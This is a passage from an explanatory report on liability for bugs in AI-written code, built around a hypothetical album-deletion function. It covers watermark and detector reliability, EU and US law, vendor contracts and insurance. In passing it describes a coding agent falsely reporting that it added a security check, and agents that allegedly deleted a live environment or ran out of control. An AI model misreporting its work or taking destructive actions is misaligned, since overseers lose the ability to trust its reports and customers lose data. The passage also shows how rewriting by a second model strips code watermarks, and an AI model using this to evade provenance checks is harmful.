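Systems tend to score better in their developers' own tests than in tests by rivals. ACW, an older watermark, was detected in 72% of programs after renaming in the MATRIX study but in none in the study by Choi and colleagues, who used different programs and interpreted the method more strictly. RoSeMary also did worse than in its developers' own test when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained it in *RoCoMark* to compare it with their own system. With half of the variables renamed, its AUROC was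 lower than RoCoMark's, which was about 0.90.

### Rewriting by another model

A developer may paste a function into a second model and ask for a cleaner version. This can change the names, structure and comments at once, and in most studies that tested it, it reduced detection more than renaming variables did.

| Watermark | Model that rewrote the code | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
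| RoSeMary | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| SWaRL, on HumanEval | Two small models | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.68–0.70 |
| SWaRL, on MBPP | The same two | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.82–0.88 |
| MATRIX | GPT-4o | Share detected | about 99% | 51–54% |
| Spread-spectrum | Four stronger models | Whole identifier recovered | 100% | 0–1.6% |
| Spread-spectrum | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Whole identifier recovered | 100% | 32.8% |
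| RoCoMark | Five models, including GPT-5.5 | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.74 on average |

MBPP is another collection of short Python exercises. The rows don't form a ranking, partly because the studies measure survival differently. Choi and colleagues require the exact 24-bit identifier, while AUROC measures how often a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one. The rewriting models also differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo left more of the mark intact because it often rewrote only part of the code, and SWaRL was tested only against models with three and seven billion parameters. SWaRL lost little on HumanEval, but its score there was modest before rewriting, and SWEET still scored slightly higher afterward.

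RoCoMark had the hardest test. Its developers trained it on code that language models had rewritten, then tested it on rewrites by five recent models. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash damaged the mark most. The developers counted only rewritten programs that still passed their tests, which makes sense because a broken program is useless. Choi and colleagues report no such check, so some of the marks lost in their study may have been in programs that no longer worked.

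An AUROC of 0.74 would be weak evidence in a dispute. With one of the five rewriting models, RoCoMark detected 46% of marked programs and falsely flagged 4.6% of unmarked ones. RoSeMary's results for Java are weaker. After rewriting, it detected 54% of marked programs at a setting that also flagged 30% of unmarked ones, so a positive result would be less than twice as likely for a marked program as for an unmarked one.

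Choi and colleagues prove that their kind of watermark can't survive a rewriter that works only from what the program does, because such a rewriter would produce the same code whether or not the original was marked. Real models also read the original text and may keep some of its names and structure, which probably explains why RoCoMark and MATRIX keep part of their signal. A model that relied less on the original text would preserve less of the signal.

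### From exercises to repositories

All six watermark studies used self-contained programs. HumanEval and MBPP exercises are often only a few lines long, and the longer files in the study by Choi and colleagues came from programming competitions. Javidnia and colleagues note that watermarking across a whole repository remains unexplored.

In a repository, watermarked functions are next to unmarked human code, and several people may edit them over months. But in these studies, scripts and models made the edits, and most tests applied only one kind of edit at a time. The album function went through renaming, a partial rewrite and a formatter. The squash merge that followed would not have damaged a watermark, because it doesn't change the final text.

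Checking more code at once can also help. Zhang and colleagues calculate that testing five RoSeMary-marked functions together would raise the z-score from 1.9 for a single function to 4.3. This works if all five came from the same model and kept their marks.

### Who can run the test

The photo company couldn't look for a watermark itself, because the detector needs the model provider's secret key. The provider has a reason to keep the key secret, because anyone who could query the detector freely could learn which changes defeat it. Choi and colleagues propose a central service that holds every provider's key and checks a file against all of them in under a second. Schools, employers and courts could submit code to it.

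No such service exists yet, and Choi and colleagues write that no watermark now in use can reliably show which model wrote a piece of code. A provider that ran its own detector would control evidence about bugs that customers might want to blame on it.

RoSeMary is meant to make the provider's answer checkable through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the secret behind it. The provider proves that the message extracted from the code is close enough to its own, and an arbitrator verifies the proof in about 0.12 seconds without seeing the message. This prevents a provider from claiming a match that the detector didn't find, but it doesn't make the match itself more reliable. An unmarked function has a one in 16 chance of matching a four-bit message exactly, and the proof of that match would still be valid.

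### Recognising a model by its style

Stylometry, the measurement of an author's habits, does not require the provider's cooperation. Programmers differ in how they name variables, indent lines, write comments and organise loops, and so do models.

Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, gave eight models the same 4,000 C programming tasks and collected 32,000 programs. They trained a classifier on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest. It distinguished between programs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two closely related models, with 97.56% accuracy. With five models from different companies, it identified the right model 95.40% of the time.

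These figures are for unedited programs, each written entirely by one model. The classifier has no option for a human author, so it would attribute a program written by a person to a model. The tasks were made from 300 templates by changing details such as numbers. If versions of the same template were in both the training and the test data, the test was easier than real use would be.

Bisztray and colleagues cite CodeMirage, a benchmark of code in ten programming languages that measures how well detectors separate AI code from human code. The detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.95 to 0.65 when another model had paraphrased the code.

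A classifier that could identify the model would still help find other code with the same recurring flaw, which is the use some kernel developers had in mind. But it would need retraining for each new model, and the five models in this test are already old.

### Files that people and models both wrote

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector for files in which AI may have written only a part. They trained one copy of a small language model on AI code and another on human code. For each token, the detector computes

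s = log p(AI) − log p(human)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the copies give to that token. If the AI copy gives it 0.4 and the human copy gives it 0.2, s is about 0.7, which points towards AI. A token that both copies find equally likely scores zero, so predictable code doesn't look like AI code just because it is predictable. The detector then combines the scores for a line, a block of lines or the whole file.

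The test used 11,773 files involving AI and 2,541 human ones, with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. Each score below is the average of two F1 scores in percent, one for finding AI files and one for finding human files. Calling every file human would score between 33 and 40.

| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrote a file from a description | 86.3 |
| Rewrote a human file | 83.3 |
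| Changed parts of a human file in place | 62.9 |
| Completed a file that a person had begun | 60.8 |
| Filled gaps inside a human file | 50.4 |

The detector did worse the more human text was left around the AI's contribution. Its simplest version, which averages the token scores, found 47% of AI files before comments were removed and 21% after. Xu and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on performance in real use.

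Xu and colleagues had models edit or extend human code, whereas in the album function a person edited the AI's code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) states that no single detector can identify AI code that developers have substantially modified, and that no study had measured how much of this code detectors catch. So nobody can give the photo company an error rate for a function in which a developer rewrote 8 of 40 lines.

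### False accusations

A false alarm does harm when it leads someone to accuse a contributor of hiding AI use. To measure the risk on real code, Xu and colleagues ran their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few programmers used AI. It wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them, depending on the version. The detector used in the vulnerability study by Wang and colleagues did far worse, labelling about 29% of human code as AI.

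Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce many wrong accusations if few files involve AI. If the detector finds 48% of AI files, as it did in the main test, 1,000 files would give these results:

| Files involving AI | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged files that are human | AI files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 67% | 5 |
| 100 | 48 | 9 | 16% | 52 |
| 500 | 242 | 5 | 2% | 258 |

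The first row might describe a project that bans AI and whose contributors mostly obey, where two out of three accusations would be wrong. The last row is probably closer to most new code in 2026. Accusations would rarely be wrong, but the detector would miss more than half of the AI files, so a clean result would be weak evidence that a file was written without AI.

The false alarm rate also varies between programming languages, and Xu and colleagues found that it was about ten times the average for the worst language. At a 7% false alarm rate, the second row would have 63 wrongly flagged files and only 48 correctly flagged ones.

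The detector is least reliable on single lines. On the pre-2022 files, it wrongly flagged 17.3% of lines and 9.9% of eight-line blocks. In a 40-line function written by a person alone, it would mark about seven lines as AI on average, nearly as many as the developer actually rewrote in the album function. Xu and colleagues warn that showing reviewers such highlights without separate calibration would make unreliable evidence look like proof.

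## What the law says when AI-written code causes harm

Detectors can rarely prove who wrote a function that people have since edited. A customer seeking compensation for a deleted album usually doesn't need that proof, because the claim is mainly against the business that supplied the faulty software, whoever wrote the code. Authorship matters when that business tries to recover its costs from someone else, or when a claim depends on showing that somebody was careless.

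### Software as a product in EU law

The most important legal text for the photo company's European customers is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive that left doubts about what counted as a product. Under both, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault.

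The new rules apply to products first supplied or used commercially in the EU from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

Software now counts as a product. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, add that this applies whether the software runs on a customer's device or as an online service. They exclude information, including "the mere source code of software". The photo service that runs the album function would therefore be a product, but a printout of the function would not.

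A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. People who store photos online can expect that strangers can't delete them, so the missing ownership check would almost certainly be a defect. The stranger's act wouldn't reduce the company's liability, because the Directive rules out a reduction when a third party contributes to the damage, and its recitals give the exploitation of a security hole as an example.

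A service launched before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it. A software update can count as a substantial modification. If the company had added album deletion to a service that could previously only store photos, a customer could argue that the update created a new hazard not covered by the company's original risk assessment, while the company would call it an ordinary new feature. For simplicity, suppose the service launched after the new rules began.

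### Which losses count

Only people can claim under the Directive, though an insurer that has taken over a person's claim or an organisation acting for injured people can also sue. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used for work, even if the data is also used privately, but covers a laptop used for both.

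| Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A family's only copy of its holiday photos | Yes, for the material loss |
| The same photos, which the company restores free of charge | No material loss to compensate |
| Photos that the owner also uses for paid work | No |
| A wedding photographer's client albums | No |
| Private photos that a stranger copied but didn't delete | No, but data protection law may apply |
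| Income the company loses while it repairs the service | No |

Even the family in the first row may receive little. Material losses include the cost of recovering data, but data with no surviving copy cannot be recovered, and holiday photos have almost no market price. Compensation for distress depends on national law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a separate right to compensation that can include non-material harm, and the Directive leaves that right intact. Small claims become easier in one respect, because the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

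The wedding photographer has to rely on a contract with the company or on other national rules, which often require proof of fault. EU lawmakers were still divided in October 2026 over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The company, the developer and the model vendor

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it developed, or markets it under their own name. The photo company meets all three descriptions if outsiders did some of the work. It would be liable whether an employee, a freelancer or an AI agent had written the album function.

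The developer is an employee who didn't put the service on the market. The Directive exempts a manufacturer who can prove this, so an employee is an unlikely target. A freelancer who sold the company a finished photo library would count as the maker of a component. The Directive lets an injured person claim from the makers of both the product and the defective component, and each can be liable for the full amount. If the family lost €600, it could collect all of it from the company, which could then try to recover some from the freelancer. The company can waive that right by contract if the freelancer's business is a micro or small enterprise.

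The model vendor's liability is less clear. One argument for it is that the agent's 40 lines are a component, since the definition includes any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product, which seems broad enough to cover them. Against that, the vendor supplied a tool for writing code and never chose to supply a photo-deletion function. It also delivered source code, which the recitals treat as information.

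A component maker also has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. A prompt is arguably an instruction. If the developer asked only for "a function that deletes an album", the vendor would say that the agent did as instructed. If the developer asked for an ownership check and the agent reported adding one, the defence would be weak.

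The other argument is that the coding agent is a defective product. The recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so the agent clearly falls under the Directive. But the family would have to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that this defect caused the loss even though two people had checked the code. An agent that occasionally forgets an access check may be no worse than people expect. The case would be stronger if the agent regularly reported checks that it hadn't written. The vendor couldn't avoid liability simply by calling the agent's behaviour unpredictable, because the recitals say that a manufacturer remains liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments.

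The Directive does not apply to free and open source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose the album function came from a volunteer's library, and the volunteer had an agent write it. The volunteer would not be liable under the Directive, and the photo company would be liable for the library's defect as if the company had written the code itself. A label disclosing that an agent wrote the code might have prompted the company to check it more closely, but the company would still be liable.

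### Updates and contract terms

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it launched the product. This defence fails for software that the manufacturer still controls, and being able to supply updates counts as control. If the developer added the faulty function two years after launch, the company would be as liable as if the service had launched with it.

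A missing update can also make the company liable. Suppose it sold a gallery program for home computers and learned of a security hole that let attackers erase files. The Directive doesn't oblige it to publish a fix, but it can't use the late-defect defence if the missing update was necessary for safety. A customer who carelessly ignores an available update may receive less compensation, or none.

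The company can't avoid this liability through its terms of service, because the Directive invalidates contract terms that exclude or limit liability towards the injured person. National laws can't cap that liability either. A clause such as "we accept no responsibility for lost data" would have no effect on the family's claim, though it might still bind the wedding photographer, whose loss the Directive doesn't cover.

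### Provenance records as evidence

An injured person seldom knows how the software works. Once they have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, Article 9 allows the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the evidence in an understandable form, and the recitals say that disclosure can include documents the company has to compile for the purpose. The company can ask for evidence in return, for instance about the injured person's backups.

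The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose what it should, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. When the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as examples of such complexity. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

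To prove the defect, the family would want the server logs that show the stranger's account deleting the family's album, and a build attestation that shows which version of the code was running. They wouldn't need the agent's transcript, because the missing check is a defect no matter who left it out. A court might even refuse to order disclosure of the whole session because it is unnecessary.

The transcript is more valuable in disputes about fault, and it can help either side. If the agent warned that the function had no ownership check and the developer ignored the warning, the wedding photographer could use the transcript to show that the developer was careless. If the developer asked for the check and the agent falsely reported adding it, the company could use the transcript against the vendor. Whoever relies on a transcript will have to show that nobody altered it, which is easier if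 the company signed it when it was recorded.

A claimant who sues only the company may not get the vendor's logs under Article 9, which covers evidence held by a party to the lawsuit. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or could have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue generally ends ten years after the product's launch. A company that keeps transcripts for 12 months, the minimum Birkholz and colleagues recommend, may have deleted them long before a claim arrives. The Directive doesn't require the company to keep them, but the company has to prove its own defences, and its lack of records could make it easier for a claimant to argue that their case is excessively difficult to prove.

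Insurers have a similar interest. In *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, published in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, Charpentier (2026) writes that AI-assisted development can obscure who specified, generated, reviewed and approved a piece of code, and asks whether a company could reconstruct that sequence after a loss.

### National laws

EU countries have to write the Directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and they may make the protection stronger or weaker only where the Directive allows it. Germany has done so. The Bundestag, the German parliament, was due to vote on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the law had passed. The law covers apps, other software and AI systems, and lets consumers claim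 for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Its consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, and on 4 December Januschewsky reported that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive binds governments, and people generally can't enforce one directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its new law, a family there would have to sue under the old law, which Austrian courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible.

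### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after damage, while the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is meant to prevent such damage. Regulators enforce the act, and because it is a regulation, it applies without national laws to implement it. It covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches and apps as examples.

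The Act covers an online service only if a product needs it. If the photo company offers a phone app that stores albums on the company's servers, the Act covers those servers too. If customers use only a website, the Act probably doesn't apply, although the Product Liability Directive would.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

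| What happened | Early warning | Fuller report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround |
| Severe security incident | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within a month of the fuller report |

The first two deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The duty covers products sold before the Act, so the photo company would have to report the album attack even if its app was years old. It would also have to tell affected customers.

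The company doesn't have to name the author of the faulty code in any of the reports. The final report on a severe incident must give the type of threat or the likely root cause, and "missing access check" would probably be enough. Under the Act, filing a report doesn't by itself increase the company's liability, but the report's contents could still help a customer who obtains them through a court.

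Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect data against unauthorised access and changes, test their products regularly, and list the software's components in a software bill of materials. The list must cover at least the components the product uses directly, but the Act doesn't require it to show which code a model wrote. Products already on the market are exempt from these duties unless somebody substantially modifies them. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

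The fines go to the state, but the Act may also help injured people get compensation. From December 2027, a customer who shows that an app lacks the required access controls could rely on the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect.

Manufacturers must also take care with components from third parties, including free ones. The recitals suggest checking whether a component has a history of security updates, searching databases for known vulnerabilities, or running extra tests. All of these steps can be applied to a package that an agent installs while writing the album function, but only testing is useful for the function itself, because newly generated code has no update history and no entries in a vulnerability database. The Act doesn't say whether such code is a third-party component, but this makes little difference to the photo company, which must make the whole product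 secure either way.

Volunteers who contribute to an open source project that isn't their responsibility have no duties under the Act, whether or not they use an AI agent. Organisations that give lasting support to open source software meant for commercial use, such as some foundations, are "open-source software stewards". They will have to keep a written security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they help develop the software. The Act exempts them from fines, and by its wording their duties begin only in December 2027.

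### The AI Act's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule that depends on who produced the code. It requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. *European Digital Compliance* (2026), a third-quarter review by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the new transparency duties and revised deadlines under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments.

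The article doesn't mention source code. Code is text, so a broad reading would include it. But the Act's recitals justify marking by the risks of misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, and the album function doesn't mislead anyone about where it came from. The duty also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which might cover autocomplete but is a poor description of an agent that writes 40 new lines.

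Even on the broad reading, the provider would have to mark code only as far as technically feasible. Lin and colleagues' detectors missed most short programs once the surrounding prose was removed, so a provider could argue that reliable marks on code aren't yet possible. Marking also wouldn't change liability, so the photo company would owe the family the same amount whether or not the function was marked.

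### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Directive for software, and most of the relevant law is state law. A customer who claims negligence has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of damage that the law compensates.

Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A precaution is reasonable if

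B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Juries rarely calculate it, but it shows what the argument is about.

Suppose a test that tries to delete another customer's album takes an hour to write and costs $100. Without the test, there is a 1 in 200 chance of an attack that would cause a $400,000 loss. The expected loss is $2,000, so leaving out the test is careless. A full security review that costs $3,000 would not be required on these figures.

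AI authorship can change P. If the company's own records show that its coding agent often leaves out access checks, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 50. The expected loss is then $8,000, so skipping the $3,000 review becomes careless too. The rule is the same for human and AI code, but knowing who typically makes which mistakes affects how much checking is reasonable. Labels like those some kernel developers wanted for finding a model's recurring flaws could therefore also become evidence against a company that collected them and did nothing about the flaws.

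In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls. Monroy writes about autonomous systems that exceed their limits, but a jury could reason similarly about code that nobody properly checked.

The developer could be personally negligent in theory, but in practice a claimant would sue the employer, which is liable for careless work that employees do as part of their job and is more likely to be able to pay damages.

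### Economic loss and contracts

Many negligence claims over software fail because of the economic-loss rule. A person who has lost only money, without an injury or damage to other property, generally can't recover it through negligence and has to rely on a contract. The US Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *East River Steamship* (1986) to defective ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, and left the dispute to the terms of sale.

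A wedding photographer who refunds clients $20,000 after losing their albums has suffered an economic loss. The photographer could argue that the deleted files were property, but courts have disagreed on whether data counts as property in such cases. States also differ in their exceptions to the economic loss rule.

The photographer may recover little under the contract. If it limits the photo company's liability to a year's fees, and those are $240, the $20,000 claim shrinks to $240. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits when the company was grossly negligent or caused harm on purpose. The transcript could matter again as evidence of gross negligence, because ignoring an agent's explicit warning is worse than overlooking a missing line.

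A private customer in the United States faces the same obstacles, without the Directive's right to compensation for lost data or its ban on clauses that limit liability. Neither customer has a contract with the model's vendor. To sue the vendor for negligence, a customer would have to show that the vendor owed a duty to people it never dealt with, and even then the economic-loss rule could bar the claim. The photo company does have a contract with the vendor, so whether it can recover anything depends largely on the vendor's terms.

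Most US states have strict product liability too, but courts have long been unsure whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its messages. The EU recitals make a similar distinction between software and information. But the case was about a death, so it doesn't help customers who have lost only money.

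### Court cases so far

No court appears to have decided who pays for a bug in code that a model wrote. Authorship may not come up, because the customer sues the supplier, which gains nothing by blaming its own tools. Companies may also settle such claims privately, and contracts with limits like the photographer's leave customers little to recover by suing.

The US lawsuit closest to this issue concerns the actions of AI agents. A nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to control hundreds of its agents even though it knew they were out of control.

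OpenAI is accused of failing to control its own agents, so a ruling against it would be more relevant to an incident like the reported Kiro outage at Amazon than to the album function. In the Kiro incident, an agent allegedly deleted a live environment itself. The album function did no harm until a developer submitted it, a colleague approved it and the photo company released it, so a vendor could argue that each of them had a chance to stop the deletion.

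## Contracts, insurance and proposals for sharing the loss

If the photo company compensates the families who lost albums and then asks the vendor of its coding agent to share the cost, the outcome depends mostly on the terms the company accepted when it signed up. The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor differ in detail, but under all four the customer bears nearly the whole cost of a bug.

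### What the vendors promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns the model's output and must judge whether it suits the purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic provides the output "as is" and specifically declines to promise that it is free of errors. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes business customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". GitHub's 2026 terms for individual users don't guarantee that output is free of security vulnerabilities, and they require users to review, test and validate it before use.

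Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor editor, has one contract for businesses, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, and another for individuals, Anysphere's *Terms of Service*. If a customer has a valid claim despite the disclaimers, all these vendors limit what they would pay:

| Terms | Most the vendor would pay | Losses it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees for the past 12 months | Indirect losses, including lost data and profits |
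| OpenAI, business | Fees for the past 12 months, unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with the same exception |
| Anysphere, business | Fees for the past 12 months, with the same exception | Indirect losses, and any loss of data, revenue or profits |
| Anysphere, individual | Fees for the past 6 months or $100, whichever is greater | Indirect losses, including lost profits |
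| GitHub, individual | No figure given | Lost data and profits, and indirect losses |

If the photo company paid $6,000 for the agent in the past year and the attack cost it $400,000, a 12-month cap would limit its recovery to $6,000, or 1.5% of its loss. It would probably get less. To claim under the contract, it has to show that the vendor broke a promise, and these contracts contain few promises about code. OpenAI and Anysphere promise businesses that their services will work largely as documented, but that helps only if the documentation included a promise about access checks. The company would also have to argue that the contract doesn't exclude the money it paid customers for lost data.

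Anysphere's business customers have two years from the event to bring a claim under US state law and one year to bring a federal claim. If a court counted from the day the agent wrote the album function, a claim over a flaw found 25 months later would be too late. A European family can have up to ten years from the product's launch to bring a claim, so the photo company could still owe its customers money after its own claim against the vendor had expired.

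Changing tools can destroy evidence. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise. Anysphere deletes prompts and other customer data after 31 days, with a similar exception. If the photo company had switched vendors during the nine months before the attack, the old vendor would probably have deleted its copy of the developer's prompts.

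The family has no contract with the vendor, so the vendor's cap doesn't bind the family. But the vendor may be able to pass the cost on to its customer. OpenAI's business customers must cover its costs from third-party claims related to their content, which appears to include the output they receive. GitHub's individual users accept a similar duty for claims over output they build into their products. If the family won €600 from the vendor, the vendor could use such a clause to recover the money from the photo company.

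The photo company would have no contract with the vendor to rely on if its developer had used a personal subscription at work, because the developer would be the vendor's customer. Anthropic has separate terms for people who use Claude Code through a personal plan, and GitHub (2026) applies its individual terms to everyone without a business licence for Copilot.

Disputes under these contracts may also stay out of public view, because Anthropic and OpenAI send them to arbitration, a usually private process in which an arbitrator decides instead of a court. This could be one reason courts have not yet ruled on who pays for a model's bug.

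### Terms for agents that act on their own

Some clauses deal with agents that do more than write code. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users of its "agentic features" responsible for what the agents do on their behalf and require them to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing the agents' actions. On GitHub, the person who sets up an account for a machine is responsible for what the machine does, even if other people direct it.

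Cursor can run the code it suggests without asking for approval. Under the terms set by its maker, Anysphere, customers who turn this feature on accept all the risks, including system outages, data loss and security vulnerabilities. The customer would therefore bear the loss from an incident like the reported Kiro outage at Amazon. Anysphere doesn't disclose in these terms how often the agent makes serious mistakes, though it is better placed than its customers to know.

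### Why copyright cover leaves out security bugs

Vendors are more generous about copyright. An indemnity is a promise to defend someone against a legal claim and pay any judgment. Anthropic's covers third-party claims that a customer's paid use of the service, or the resulting output, violates intellectual property rights. OpenAI and Anysphere make similar promises to business customers. Google Cloud says its indemnity covers claims "like copyright infringement", whether they arise from the output or from the data Google used in training.

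None of these promises applies to the family's complaint, which is about lost photos rather than copying. If the album function also reproduced 40 lines of someone else's project, the vendor might defend the photo company against that project's author and still owe nothing for the ownership check missing from those lines.

Ordinary editing can weaken even the copyright cover. OpenAI excludes output that someone has modified or combined with products from elsewhere. Read literally, this would exclude the album function as soon as the developer renamed its variables. Anysphere's exclusion is narrower and applies only if the alleged infringement relates to the change. A customer relying on either company's cover would want a record of which lines the model wrote and how they were later changed. Line-by-line authorship may therefore matter more in a copyright dispute than in the family's claim.

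Vendors have plausible reasons to treat the risks of copied code and bugs differently. They choose the training data and can filter out passages that match it, so they have some control over copying. But the cost of a bug such as a missing check depends on where the customer uses the code, and may range from nothing in a hobby project to $400,000 in a photo service.

*Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor added a warning in June 2025 that users bear all risks of its suggestions. In July, by contrast, GitHub extended its indemnity for large customers to preview features and their output, without the usual liability cap, according to its *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025). Customers whose contracts have no preview terms get no such defence, and GitHub limits its liability to them for previews to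 $500.

GitHub replaced its terms for business Copilot licences in March 2026. Under the old terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms*, customers kept "all responsibility" for their code, including any Copilot suggestions in it.

### What insurers exclude and offer

A company that can't recover its losses from its vendor may turn to its insurer. Standard general liability policies in the United States don't treat electronic data as tangible property, so they normally wouldn't cover lost albums. The photo company would need cyber insurance, which covers attacks and data loss, or technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' claims over faulty products and services.

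Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

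Under an exclusion that broad, the insurer could avoid paying by showing that an agent wrote the function, even though the family doesn't care who wrote it. A Co-authored-by trailer would help the insurer show this. Leaving the trailer out is also risky, because insurers often ask applicants about their practices, and a company that answers falsely can lose its cover.

Other insurers cover AI failures. Munich Re has for years insured the performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for AI tools that perform worse than expected. A policy that pays when a model gets worse might not help with the album function, because if the agent had always left out one access check in every 200, its performance would not have declined.

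### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

The law and economics scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the loss from an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, which lowers the total cost of accidents and their prevention. In a later article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare those costs and act on the comparison.

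For the album function, take the figures from the negligence example, with an expected loss of $2,000 and a test that costs $100. Suppose the company remembers to write such a test nine times out of ten. Suppose also that the vendor could halve the number of missing ownership checks by spending $1 million on training its agent to add them, which is $10 for each of 100,000 similar customers.

| Who takes the precaution | Cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
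|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Vendor only | $10 | $1,000 | $1,010 |
| Company only | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Both | $110 | $100 | $210 |

On these figures, it is better to make the company liable if only one party can be, but the cheapest result requires both to be liable. Present contracts give the company a reason to write the test but give the vendor little reason, beyond its reputation, to improve the agent. The company could in theory offer to pay more for a better agent or a warranty, but a small customer accepts standard terms and doesn't know how often the agent leaves out checks.

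Who should bear the loss also depends on the kind of mistake. The vendor can correct a mistake that its tool repeats across thousands of projects, but only the company using the tool knows, for example, that members of a family plan may delete each other's albums while guests may not.

Human review looks cheap for a single function but expensive for everything an agent writes. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and costs $100 an hour, reading the 40-line album function costs $20. If the agent produces 4,000 lines a day, reading one day's code takes 20 hours and costs $2,000, and the reviewer doesn't know in advance which 40 lines matter.

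The photo company has cheaper options than reading all the code. It could route every request through one piece of code that checks ownership, test whether one customer can read or change another's data, and reserve careful reading for code that handles logins and deletion. A reviewer usually can't make those decisions alone. The cheapest avoider is then the company rather than the colleague who clicked "approve", because the company decides how much code the agent writes and what has to happen before release.

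### Proposals tested on the deleted albums

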